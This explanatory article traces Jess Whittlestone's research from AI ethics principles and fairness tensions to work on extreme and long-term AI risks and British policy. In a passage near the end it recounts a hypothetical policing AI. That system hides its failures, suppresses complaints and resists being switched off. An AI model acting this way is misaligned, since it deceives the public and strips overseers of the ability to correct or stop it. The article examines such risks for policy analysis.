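# Jess Whittlestone on AI ethics and catastrophic risk: how the position developed

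## The split between AI ethics and AI safety, and Whittlestone's place in it

Jess Whittlestone is a British researcher on AI policy. She worked at the University of Cambridge from 2018 and joined the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank on extreme risks, in 2022. Her early papers were about AI ethics. Her later work is mainly about the risk that the most capable AI systems contribute to a catastrophe. She has argued that governments need many of the same measures to address both sets of problems. Different research communities work on each set, and they have often treated each other as rivals.

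Researchers in the AI ethics community are concerned mainly with fairness, privacy, accountability and other effects of AI on people and society. Those in the AI safety community focus mainly on preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control of advanced AI. The names are a little misleading, because safety researchers often make ethical arguments and a biased medical system is unsafe in the ordinary sense.

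Present harms are damage that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions or breaches of privacy. An extreme risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale. It is catastrophic if it threatens mass death or comparable damage from which humanity could still recover, and existential if it threatens extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Diffuse societal harms, such as growing inequality, weakened democracy or concentrated power, build up gradually with no single incident behind them. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Writers commonly sort these concerns into "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) criticised this division in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* for conflating several different questions.

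### What each side argues

Researchers in AI ethics start from systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the community's roots to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. The community usually explains a harmful system as one that has absorbed old inequities and now applies them at scale. In 2016 Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* that racial bias in software used to assess criminals in the United States was bringing African-Americans harsher sentences. She called warnings about superintelligent machines "a distraction from the very real problems" of AI today. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, quoted the article as representative of its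 side.

It is hard to dispute that such harms are real and fall heavily on people who were already badly treated. The distraction argument is the further claim that concern about extinction draws money, talent and political attention away from present harms, so that justice for living people has to wait until somebody has dealt with a speculative danger. This claim needs evidence that the money and attention would otherwise have gone to present harms. A grant for research on controlling future AI may come from a donor who would never have paid for work on fairness.

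AI safety researchers start from what more capable systems could do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the field's founding worry, that people might be unable to control a machine much more intelligent than themselves. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned that worry into five engineering problems, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

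Baum set out the reasoning for putting this before harms that are already happening. All human lives count equally, including future ones, and far more people could live in the future than are alive today. Some kinds of AI could end civilization or change its course, so even a small chance of that outweighs almost anything that affects only the present generation. Philosophers call this view longtermism. It has greatly influenced effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and, through that movement, AI safety. Baum found it ironic that the principle of equality that makes people oppose racial bias also leads longtermists to pass over it.

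The argument for putting extreme risks first needs to count future generations only if the probability of extinction is low. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance is one in a million. Counting only the 8 billion or so people now alive, the expected loss (probability multiplied by lives) is 8,000, less than many ordinary policy problems cause. Adding a trillion possible future people raises it to about a million. But if the chance is one in a hundred, the expected loss among the living alone is 80 million. Much of the disagreement is therefore about probability, and someone who thinks the probability is high can put extreme risks first while caring only about people alive now. Timing also matters, because an agency can withdraw a biased system and compensate at least some of the people it wronged, but extinction cannot be remedied afterwards.

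Another complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is that ethics research is hard to use because its calls for justice or inclusivity often lack technical detail that an engineer could build into a model. That seems fair for model design, but a legislator or a court can act on the same research without changing the model.

### Attempts at reconciliation

Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists", groups that do not quite match AI ethics and AI safety. His presentists include Crawford, but also the many computer scientists who work on near-term systems because they regard anything else as unscientific speculation. His futurists include people who want to build human-level AI simply as an intellectual feat. Baum therefore proposed a different division, between "societalists", who want AI developed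 for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who want it developed for its own sake.

He then looked for work that all societalists could share. They could make concern for social consequences a normal part of being an AI researcher. He thought a norm that took hold over discrimination or self-driving cars would still be there when more powerful systems arrived, much as norms against slavery and racism have lasted. They could also pursue technical research that applies to any AI. His example was *Concrete Problems*, which discusses near-term accidents, though its co-author Dario Amodei considered the same problems relevant to long-term AI. In policy, they could get AI experts into government, set up lasting institutions and write rules general enough to survive changes in the technology.

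All this is sensible, but it covers only work that both sides would welcome anyway. Baum was looking for opportunities that "require no compromise or other sacrifice". A funder with one grant to give, or a minister with time for one bill, still has to choose. Baum often advised emphasising near-term AI, because AI researchers and policymakers care more about it. A futurist who thinks time is short has less reason than a presentist to accept that advice.

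Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), colleagues of Whittlestone's at Cambridge, called the divide a mistake in their two-page *Nature Machine Intelligence* comment, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They argued that people worried about the long term should look to the present because research directions, policies and collaborations that take shape now could significantly affect later outcomes. People worried about the present, in turn, could benefit from the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. The argument looks lopsided, because it gives safety researchers a reason to care about today's policies as a means to their own ends, but gives ethics researchers only planning methods and no particular reason to think that extinction deserves their time.

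Others continued trying to reconcile the two sides. Baum returned to the problem in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020), which proposed the medium term as common ground. *Bridging the gap* borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from legal theory, in which people agree on a course of action without agreeing on the reasons for it.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, are much less hopeful. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, they take long-term risks seriously and grant that the two kinds of work could in theory inform each other, but they reject the expected-value reasoning. Once someone multiplies a guessed probability by a nearly infinite number of future lives, they argue, no violation of rights today is large enough to matter, and the two perspectives stay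 at odds "because one framework is designed to override the other". They add that the probabilities come from polling experts about something without precedent, and so should not be used in such calculations.

Loi and colleagues also suspect that the method favours dangers with short causal chains. They think longtermists neglect a longer one, in which human rights violations could erode democracy and weakened democracies could then fail to coordinate against an existential threat. They consider this route about as plausible as a disaster caused by misaligned AI, but concede that showing the method is biased would take empirical research.

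Their criticism is strong against anyone whose priorities rest on a tiny probability and a vast future, but much weaker against someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely enough to threaten people alive today. If the point about subjective probabilities is more than a warning against false precision, it would also count against governments' planning for wars, which relies on the same sort of judgment. The paper also doesn't rule out that a particular law could reduce both kinds of harm, whatever its supporters think about future generations.

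### How separate the communities are

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the split. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, most of which cover machine learning or language processing in general, while three focus on ethics, fairness or security. They searched the papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, and kept 6,442 papers. Of these, 44.6% contained only safety terms, 45.9% only ethics terms, and 9.5% both. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set, linking any two who had written a paper together.

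In this network, 83.1% of links stay within one community, whereas chance alone would give about half for two groups of similar size. The share is lower for each group taken separately, because a link between the communities counts against both groups but only once in the total. Of the links that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% lead to another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%. Roytburg and Miller also found that a chain of five or fewer co-authorships could connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

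They describe the connection between the communities as fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths from one to the other. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the figure is still 52.9% with shuffled labels. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific people having very many co-authors.

A bigger reservation is that only the specialists keep to themselves, and 51% of the 4,564 regular authors are not specialists in this sense, having used both kinds of terms across their papers. The three percentages for links are arithmetically consistent only if the count has two groups, so it must either omit these mixed authors or assign them to a side. Co-authorship also doesn't measure who reads whom, and the sample leaves out journals and reports, where much policy research appears.

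### The dispute in British policy

In Britain the disagreement became one about what the government should regulate. In *No need to wait for the future* (May 2023), Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, the Oxford Internet Institute's director of research, responded to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about advanced AI by arguing that the danger was already here. That October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that Britain would not "rush to regulate" a technology that nobody yet understood. Mittelstadt objected, in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), that this ignored years of research on how AI works and how to reduce its social and ethical risks.

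Sunak's government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park the following week, in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration, and Britain launched an AI Safety Institute. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, Mittelstadt called the results more like "a step in the wrong direction". The organisers had defined safety narrowly, around "long-term existential risks, cybersecurity, and terrorism", and had in effect ignored a decade of work on the systems people already use. Frontier AI, he said, should not become an excuse for leaving well-established harms unregulated. (His list shows how badly the usual labels fit, since cyberattacks and terrorism are hardly distant prospects.)

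His Oxford colleagues were divided. Lulu Shi, a lecturer in education, also thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from existing harms such as the surveillance of marginalised groups. Ciaran Martin, a professor of public management who did not believe in "killer robots", replied to critics in general that the alternative to the summit was "nothing at all". The legal philosopher John Tasioulas noted that the declaration the countries signed stretched "safety" to include human rights and the UN's development goals. That weakens the complaint about definitions. It hardly affects Mittelstadt's main point, though, because the declaration was largely symbolic, as Tasioulas himself suspected, and Sunak still held that it was too early to legislate.

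In a February 2024 report on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee likewise called the government's view of safety too narrow. The committee agreed only partly with Mittelstadt on the remedy. It wanted more attention to near-term security and societal risks, but also to the economic opportunities.

By October 2026 AI companies were themselves warning of existential risks from their products. In *AI's existential crisis* (2026), Mittelstadt and Wachter started from those warnings and argued that the public, which funds and fuels the technology, should demand more than promises of economic growth. Breese reported in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (2026) that British ministers were still struggling to decide how far rules should go and which risks to target.

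### Whittlestone's career

Whittlestone came to these questions from outside computer science. She studied mathematics and philosophy at Oxford and, according to *Jess Whittlestone*, a short profile on the Effective Altruism website, played a key role in developing the coaching and research of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of that movement. In her doctorate in behavioural science at Warwick, she examined whether people are as irrational as psychologists often claim and concluded that they are not. In *Meet the Researcher* (2021), an interview published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), she traced her interest in AI to a year of part-time work during the doctorate at the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public policy. She advised government departments there on data science and machine learning, and was struck by how keen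 officials were to use tools they did not really understand. In early 2018 she applied for a postdoctoral post at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), and she went on to work both there and at CSER, its sister organisation. She became deputy director of their AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme before CLTR appointed her Head of AI Policy from March 2022. By 2026 GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, listed Hamish Hobbs as CLTR's Director of AI Policy, which suggests that Whittlestone no longer leads that work.

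Judging by its affiliations, Whittlestone's career leans towards AI safety. 80,000 Hours belongs to the movement that AlgorithmWatch criticises, and both CSER and CLTR exist to study or reduce extreme risks. Yet the AI that first caught her attention was ordinary software in government departments. A profile in TIME placed her in neither of two camps, but it described a different split, between people who doubt both the power of AI and the intentions of the companies building it and people who believe in both. According to TIME, she stood apart because she was concerned that many people working on AI safety and governance lack independence, since they have jobs in the industry and so a conflict of interest.

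## The early position: ethical tensions, and four questions in place of two labels

Whittlestone's early work at Cambridge dealt with AI that hospitals, courts and companies were already using or would soon use. By 2019 governments, companies and professional bodies had published many lists of principles for such systems. The drafters largely agreed that AI should serve the common good, not harm people or undermine their rights, and respect fairness, privacy and autonomy. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) wondered whether this agreement was substantial or whether the drafters had simply read one another's work. They argued that, either way, it gave little help to people making decisions.

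### Why principles do not settle cases

Whittlestone and her co-authors compared AI ethics with medical ethics, which has relied for decades on four principles: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, and justice. Even the strongest supporters of those principles accept that doctors also need an account of how each one applies to a given situation and how to weigh them when they conflict. Most lists of AI ethics principles lacked such an account. Everybody can support a principle like "the benefit of humanity" because it commits them to almost nothing. A promise not to build autonomous weapons is specific enough to hold a company to, but it covers only one sector and plenty of people reject it.

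Principles also conflict with each other. A House of Lords committee had declared it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. But some algorithms that can't do this can diagnose certain conditions more accurately than doctors. A hospital that followed the rule strictly would have to reject a tool that might save lives, even if every patient wanted it.

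Whittlestone and colleagues called a conflict between two important values or goals a "tension" when it appears necessary to give up one to get the other. Some of these conflicts come only from the limits of current technology, so the sacrifice may not always be necessary.

Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues developed the idea into a research plan for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, in a longer report from the same year, *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence* (2019). They reviewed more than 100 academic papers, held three workshops and picked out four central tensions. Accurate predictions can conflict with fair treatment, better public services with people's control over their data, and convenient automation with the skills that give people dignity. The fourth, less familiar tension is between personalisation and solidarity.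 A welfare state depends partly on nobody knowing who will fall ill. If an insurer can forecast each customer's future medical and care needs, those with low forecast needs have less reason to pay into a common fund.

The report also showed how much people who use the same word can disagree. Suppose a health service wants its algorithm to be fair to all patients. An egalitarian would check whether it produces equal outcomes for every group. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off would want the best result for them, even if the gap between groups widened. Someone who ties fairness to free choice would first have to decide whether smoking and obesity are choices. The report noted that a libertarian and a social democrat arguing about fairness disagree over what justice requires, so a better definition will not resolve their disagreement.

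### A worked example: predicting reoffending

Whittlestone and colleagues described a jurisdiction that adopts an algorithm to help decide bail and parole by estimating whether defendants will reoffend. The algorithm is very accurate on average, but among defendants who do not reoffend, it wrongly classes black defendants as high-risk at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The company that makes it keeps its workings secret, so defendants can hardly challenge the result.

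The report pointed out that it is often mathematically impossible to satisfy several plausible definitions of fairness at once, so the unequal error rates are not necessarily a bug. As an invented example, suppose a court uses an algorithm to assess 1,000 people in each of two groups, and that 500 people in group A and 200 in group B will reoffend. In both groups, the algorithm labels 80% of future reoffenders high-risk, and 80% of the people it labels high-risk do reoffend, so the label means the same thing in either group.

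In group A the algorithm labels 500 people high-risk, 100 of them wrongly. That is 20% of the 500 who would not have reoffended. In group B it labels 200 people high-risk, 40 of them wrongly, which is 5% of the 800 who would not have reoffended. A harmless person in group A is therefore four times as likely to get the wrong label. The court could close the gap by requiring a higher score before it calls anyone in group A high-risk, but it would then miss more of that group's reoffenders, and the label would no longer mean the same thing in both groups. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, no programmer can remove the conflict. (The recorded rates may themselves be misleading, for instance if the police watch one group more closely.)

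The report distinguished true dilemmas, in which the values themselves conflict, from dilemmas in practice, which come from the limits of current technology or a lack of time and money, and from false dilemmas, in which people have overlooked another option. The reoffending case arguably contains all three. Equal error rates conflict with a risk label that means the same thing for every group, so this is a true dilemma and somebody has to choose. If the algorithm does badly for a minority because the data on that group are poor, the dilemma is one in practice, and the state can collect better data or wait. The secrecy is a false dilemma if the state can refuse to buy software that defendants cannot examine.

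For true dilemmas, Whittlestone and colleagues warned against relying on cost–benefit analysis alone, because putting numbers on costs and benefits can obscure controversial value judgements. They wanted public deliberation, in which experts and moderators guide small groups of citizens through the issue. Deliberation could make a decision more legitimate, but a court would still need a rule if the citizens remained divided.

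Stephen Cave, CFI's director and a co-author of both works, criticised principles more sharply in the Nuffield Foundation's *AI ethics must move beyond lists of ‘principles’*. He said that they risked distracting people from "measures with real bite, like regulation". The report itself dealt mainly with research priorities. Even a later defence of principles, *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance*, accepts that they are hard to translate into explicit rules and design guidelines.

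None of this was about catastrophic risk. In a footnote, the report left the longer-term challenges of advanced AI to other groups, though it called for work on how the two sets of priorities relate. However, one of the tensions it gave as an example was between getting the benefits of AI quickly and "taking extreme caution with the safety and robustness of advanced systems".

### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

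The following year, Whittlestone took up the connection in a paper with Carina Prunkl of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the groups to which the long-term questions were left in the footnote. They contributed equally, so the paper is evidence that Whittlestone shared its position, but not of which ideas were hers. They argued that researchers were using two labels for time to mean several things that have little to do with time.

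One career guide, for example, defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. The first definition is based on timing and the second on the state of the technology. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* adds a third criterion, certainty, by contrasting immediate challenges with concerns that are "less certain". The labels had come to stand for two groups of issues, and people could choose the same group for different reasons. A researcher might study today's systems out of a special concern for people now alive, because advanced AI seemed too far off to predict, or because today's problems seemed as serious as any future ones.

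Prunkl and Whittlestone used a 2016 dispute to illustrate the problem. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed they would arrive soon. Etzioni had treated a "long-term" worry as a forecast of when such systems would arrive. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's view, the real disagreement was about how important and how feasible it was to work on the danger now, which a survey about dates could not settle.

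They proposed replacing the two labels with four dimensions, each a matter of degree:

| Dimension | At one end | At the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current AI systems | Much more advanced AI systems |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects much further in the future |
| Certainty | Well-understood issues | Uncertain and speculative issues |
| Extremity | Effects of any size | Effects on a particularly large scale |

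When people call an issue "long-term", they might be referring to capabilities or impacts. Certainty and extremity help explain why someone chooses one problem over another.

The authors then plotted capabilities from left to right and impacts from bottom to top. A self-driving car accident belongs at the bottom left, because the technology exists and the injury is immediate. Loss of control of far more advanced AI belongs towards the top right. Lasting inequality from present-day algorithms belongs at the top left, a combination that the old labels obscure. If software like that in the reoffending example keeps more people from one group in prison, their families could be poorer long after the court has stopped using it.

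Prunkl and Whittlestone said that their research was mostly in this upper-left area, on medium-to-long-term effects of near-to-medium-term capabilities, because others had neglected it. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's profile of Whittlestone, which lists work from as late as 2021, likewise describes her focus as what people can do today to make AI safe and beneficial in the long term. So although her early papers were about AI ethics, she was already interested in more than present harms.

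They recommended that researchers say which sense of "near-term" or "long-term" they mean, state the beliefs behind their priorities, and try to understand why others have different ones. They also suggested that conferences and journals could give people a place to debate those beliefs directly.

### What the four dimensions cannot settle

Prunkl and Whittlestone conceded that the most extreme dangers tend to be speculative and that the best-understood problems are often smaller. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, while funders such as the Open Philanthropy Project gave priority to developments that would affect more people more deeply. Prunkl and Whittlestone replied that researchers could look for problems with fairly high stakes that were still close enough to current trends to study. This is good advice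 for someone choosing a research topic but, like Baum's search for common ground, it does not help a funder who has to choose between the two kinds of problem.

Deeper disagreements also remain. Some are about values, such as whether people owe more to the living than to future generations, or whether the worst-off come first. Others are about facts, above all how fast AI will progress and whether anyone can usefully prepare for it. Separating the two shows what could change somebody's mind. Evidence of rapid progress should persuade someone who ignores advanced AI because it seems remote, but not necessarily someone who believes the worst-off come first.

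Even the link between values and priorities is weaker than the paper suggests. It says that someone who puts the worst-off first is likely to work on fairness or social justice. But such a person could also work on preventing extinction, if they count future people equally and think that early death is worse than the injustices they could otherwise relieve. They might also fear a lasting tyranny whose victims would be worse off than anyone alive today.

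A longtermist can object more strongly to the upper-left corner. Someone who thinks in centuries or millions of years would not count an injustice lasting several decades as long-term, and it is far from obvious how today's sentencing software or privacy norms could still cause serious harm in the year 3000. The paper raises the question of whether such effects could be very long-lasting and irreversible but does not describe a mechanism. Whittlestone returned to the subject in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022), which she co-wrote and whose five areas include power and inequality. The objection seems right about the 2020 paper, though it matters less to readers who consider fifty years of deeper inequality long enough.

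Part of the trouble is in the scheme itself. Prunkl and Whittlestone listed five things that the labels conflate, including when an issue arises and how long its consequences last, but one of their four dimensions, impacts, has to cover both. An extinction next year would be immediate and permanent, so it has no clear place on a line from immediate effects to distant ones.

### How others responded

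The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) called the paper "much needed" and welcomed its concrete language for researchers to discuss one another's work. The summary also contains a small error that illustrates the need for such language. Prunkl and Whittlestone had listed "race dynamics", safety researchers' term for competition to build AI first, among the long-term issues, but the summary changed this to "race relations".

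*Bridging the gap* gives another reason to be careful with the labels: a perceived split can become a self-fulfilling prophecy even if it rests on a misunderstanding. It describes the split as "fuzzy" and treats time as only one way of dividing the field.

In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) proposed using the risk matrix that companies use, which places each danger by its likelihood and impact. They did not discuss the four dimensions. They were responding to the dispute over a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In their illustration, runaway AI is unlikely but would be devastating, while biased decisions are almost certain but do less damage overall. An organisation can then respond to each in proportion, much as a chemical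 company guards against spills this year while it plans for the end of its carbon-intensive business.

The matrix's categories resemble certainty and extremity, but likelihood differs from certainty because people can be very unsure how a danger works and still think it probable. The matrix is more useful to a minister who has to rank dangers, because using it requires a judgement about each one. But it also requires a probability for extinction, the number on which the two communities disagree most.

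Sætra and Danaher saw a more basic limit, which is that some critics regard the choice of which risks to discuss as an exercise of power and would not fill in a matrix at all. The linguist Emily Bender said that people worried about existential risk were "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru linked that group's ideology to eugenics. Prunkl and Whittlestone's advice to understand other people's motives has the same limit, because these critics think they already understand those motives.

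The four dimensions also fit other critics well. The legal scholar Ryan Calo answered the 2023 statement by saying that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by accelerating inequality, the decline of reliable information and the exploitation of natural resources. Under the old labels, Calo would be on the near-term side because he wanted attention on what was already happening. But the fear that current systems will do humanity lasting damage belongs in the upper-left corner of Prunkl and Whittlestone's chart, near their own work.

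### The capabilities axis in 2026

In 2020, "current systems" mostly meant narrow ones, such as software for medical diagnosis or predictive policing, and broad capabilities were associated with future, more advanced AI. General-purpose models that can write software and carry out long tasks are now in everyday use. The axis runs from "current" to "much more advanced", so what belongs at its left-hand end changes as the technology does, and an issue can move from right to left without itself changing. The same terms can therefore refer to different systems in two papers written six years apart.

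This is less damaging than it would have been to a simple two-way division, because Prunkl and Whittlestone expected many intermediate advances well short of superintelligence and wanted people to study them. Rapid progress has also weakened the argument that advanced AI can be left until later because there is plenty of time. But it has made the flaw in the impacts axis more serious. While powerful AI seemed decades away, a danger from it was both late to arrive and lasting in its effects, so one axis could represent both timing and duration. Someone who now expects such a danger within a few years has to separate the two.

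Some later work does not use the axis. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees of loss of control and plots twelve scenarios from the literature, using economic impact as a proxy for severity and persistence. Persistence means duration, which the impacts axis left unclear. The time labels remain in use, however. In 2025 Loi and colleagues sorted risks into short-term, mid-term and long-term.

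A system's capabilities may also be a poor guide to how hard it is to control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares what AI can do with people's combined ability to understand, monitor and interrupt it, and concedes that there is no agreed measure of either. It argues that fairly limited systems can be difficult to control if people deploy enough of them or connect them to important decisions. A modest model that runs part of a power grid may then need closer supervision than a much more capable one that only drafts letters, even though the letter-writing model would sit further right on the capabilities axis.

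## The turn toward extreme risks, and how far it was a change of view

Prunkl and Whittlestone had placed their own research in the part of their chart for fairly ordinary AI with effects far into the future. In an April 2021 interview with CSER, Whittlestone gave a more alarming reason to work there. She said that AI well short of human intelligence could also have extreme effects, and that researchers and officials still had no clear picture of the most important ways this might happen. Most people who worried about AI's long-term effects, she said, pictured machines that match or exceed human intelligence and take control of the future from humans. She thought these scenarios were worth preparing for, but "quite a narrow way" of thinking about AI and existential risk.

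The idea that AI could cause extreme harm without being superintelligent connects Whittlestone's early work to her later work. If it is right, today's court software may be an early stage of a much larger problem, and people who study such software and people who study extinction may have more to learn from each other. She said only that AI might "contribute to" existential risk, and it is much easier to show that AI makes a war or a pandemic somewhat worse than to show that it could end humanity by itself.

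### Three strands of research in 2021

Whittlestone described her research as having three strands, which she listed from most to least developed. In the first, she and Sam Clarke, a researcher at CFI, were mapping the ways AI could contribute to extreme risk without reaching superintelligence.

She called the second "mid-term AI". It covered products that might emerge in five to ten years from techniques that already attracted a lot of research, such as generative models (which produce text or images). She saw a "sweet spot" here, where people might foresee the uses of a technology early enough to prepare for them. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, an unsigned University of Cambridge essay, explains that such a window is appealing because nobody can predict the effects of a technology well before it develops, and once the effects are obvious it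 is often too late to change them. Concern about racial bias in parole software, for instance, became widespread only after well-publicised mistakes.

Generative models were a good choice of subject, but the method works worst when progress is fast, which is when governments most need the warning. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the interview, so anyone relying on five years' notice got much less.

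The third strand was about public participation. Most research on the future of AI collects experts' predictions. Whittlestone wanted a much wider range of people to imagine the futures they would and would not like, because people's choices today help decide which future happens. But according to the Cambridge essay, existing methods tend to favour either deep expertise or broad participation, and none is perfectly suited to combining them.

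Asked why she worked on existential risk, Whittlestone said that there were many ways to make the world better, and that this one suited someone who liked big philosophical questions but also wanted practical work. She did not argue that future generations outweigh the living. She also said that making powerful technologies safe would require reducing inequality, holding powerful actors to account and giving more people a voice, aims that most AI ethics researchers share.

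### From a present trend to a lasting harm

The work with Clarke appeared in 2022 as *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*. By "long-term", Clarke and Whittlestone meant effects that many future generations would feel, and they suggested a hundred years as a rough starting point. The survey partly supplies the mechanism that the 2020 paper lacked.

An effect could qualify by changing the chance of a global catastrophe or of human extinction. It could also qualify by fixing some feature of the world in place for an extremely long time, or by making the world persistently better or worse. Clarke and Whittlestone reviewed the literature for effects of these kinds and grouped them into five areas:

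| Area | Possible lasting benefit | Possible lasting harm | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Breakthroughs such as an end to disease | Dangerous pathogens become easier to make, and regulation falls further behind | Probably large effects, but unclear whether good or bad |
| Cooperation and conflict | Better translation and more credible commitments between states | Automated military decisions escalate a conflict by mistake | More likely bad on the current path |
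| Power and inequality | Economic growth reduces poverty | A small group gains control and keeps it | More extreme concentration is a real possibility |
| Epistemics (how people produce information and judge claims) | Earlier warning of epidemics and better tools for reasoning | Persuasion tools and filtered news destroy trust | More reason for worry than for optimism |
| Values | AI helps people cooperate and think through moral questions | AI systems with unintended goals take control | Either is possible |

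Power shows how a trend that is already visible could turn into a lasting harm. Joined together, the developments that Clarke and Whittlestone describe would run as follows:

1. A company with more data, computing power and talent builds better products and wins more customers, which brings it still more data, computing power and talent.
2. AI takes over a large amount of manual and office work. Many people lose their jobs, and competition for the remaining ones pushes wages down.
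3. Labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Most people can no longer support themselves by working, and the few who own the capital and the AI systems control the economy.
4. The owners use AI for surveillance and manipulation to suppress opposition, or let AI systems that share their aims run society. Unlike human successors, those systems could keep the same aims for a very long time.

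Step three already requires AI that can do nearly all paid work, which is close to the human-level intelligence that Whittlestone wanted to look beyond. The chain requires big advances on the systems of 2022, though not superintelligence.

The weakest step seems to be the one from economic to political control. A government could tax the owners and pay everyone else, and voters would have good reason to demand it. Clarke and Whittlestone also noted that earlier waves of automation had differing effects on inequality, and that there was little analysis of where these trends lead in the long run. The outcome also depends on all four steps happening. If each had an even chance of following from the one before (an invented figure), the whole sequence would have a chance of about 6%. That is still a high risk of permanent tyranny, but a government could prevent it by stopping any one of the steps.

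The older worry about control remains in the survey. In one of its scenarios, based on work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, police forces adopt AI that minimises reported crime. At first reports fall because the system is good at policing, so the state trains fewer officers and comes to depend on it. But the system can also reduce reports by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. A capable enough version would do both, and would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because reported crime would rise without it.

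Clarke and Whittlestone saw a small version of this fault in existing predictive policing software. But the later stages of the scenario require a system that can deceive a whole population, so it is weak evidence that modest AI can cause a catastrophe. It is better evidence that a badly chosen target, a familiar problem in AI ethics, can grow into a loss of control. In 2022 they wrote that such failures looked like amusing anecdotes. But by February 2026 CLTR had a prototype for detecting real incidents of this kind, according to the copy of its web page in Longterm Wiki's *AI*.

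### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh later distinguished between decisive and accumulative existential risks. A decisive risk is the risk of a sudden, overwhelming event, typically a takeover by superintelligent AI. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

Clarke and Whittlestone had made a similar distinction about power. They thought a group could gain control suddenly, as the Spanish conquistadors did in the Americas, or gradually, as Western values spread across much of the world. Their scenario about epistemics is even closer to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. In it, AI-generated falsehoods and personalised news gradually weaken people's trust in public advice, causing very few deaths at first. Then a virus worse than Covid-19 arrives, and too few people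 listen to the health authorities. Their scenario about power fits less well, because it requires no final shock and ends in lasting oppression instead of collapse.

If risks can accumulate, a diffuse societal harm such as growing inequality may be part of an extreme risk rather than a competing concern. This fits Whittlestone's position well, but it may be too broad. Almost anything that weakens a society could then count as contributing to existential risk, and the label would no longer help anyone set priorities.

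One way round this is to set a threshold. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, a 2026 paper by CLTR researchers Stead and Hobbs, reserves "extreme" for cases that meet three conditions. AI must enable one or a few actors to gain power, they must use that power to severely disempower most people, and the arrangement must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. An ordinary monopoly would not qualify. Stead and Hobbs thank Whittlestone for comments on a draft, but this does not show that she agrees with all of it.

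### Into policy on extreme risks

Whittlestone was still at Cambridge when she first contributed to a CLTR report. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) set out how the British government could prepare for extreme risks, with chapters on biosecurity and AI. It gave the loss of a tenth of humanity as a rough scale for a global catastrophe. The report had eleven authors, so Whittlestone may not share every view in it, such as Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century. The AI chapter is better evidence of her own views, because she wrote it with only two others, Jade Leung of OpenAI and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

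Their boldest claim was that widespread use of existing AI, not only future AI, "could lead or contribute to" extreme risks. They divided these risks into misuse, accidents and structural change. But their examples do not support the claim. For misuse they mentioned fake videos that disrupt politics, and for accidents a self-driving car crash, neither of which comes close to killing a tenth of humanity. Their structural risks, such as mass unemployment or extreme concentration of power, could be that serious, but they expected those to appear in the longer term.

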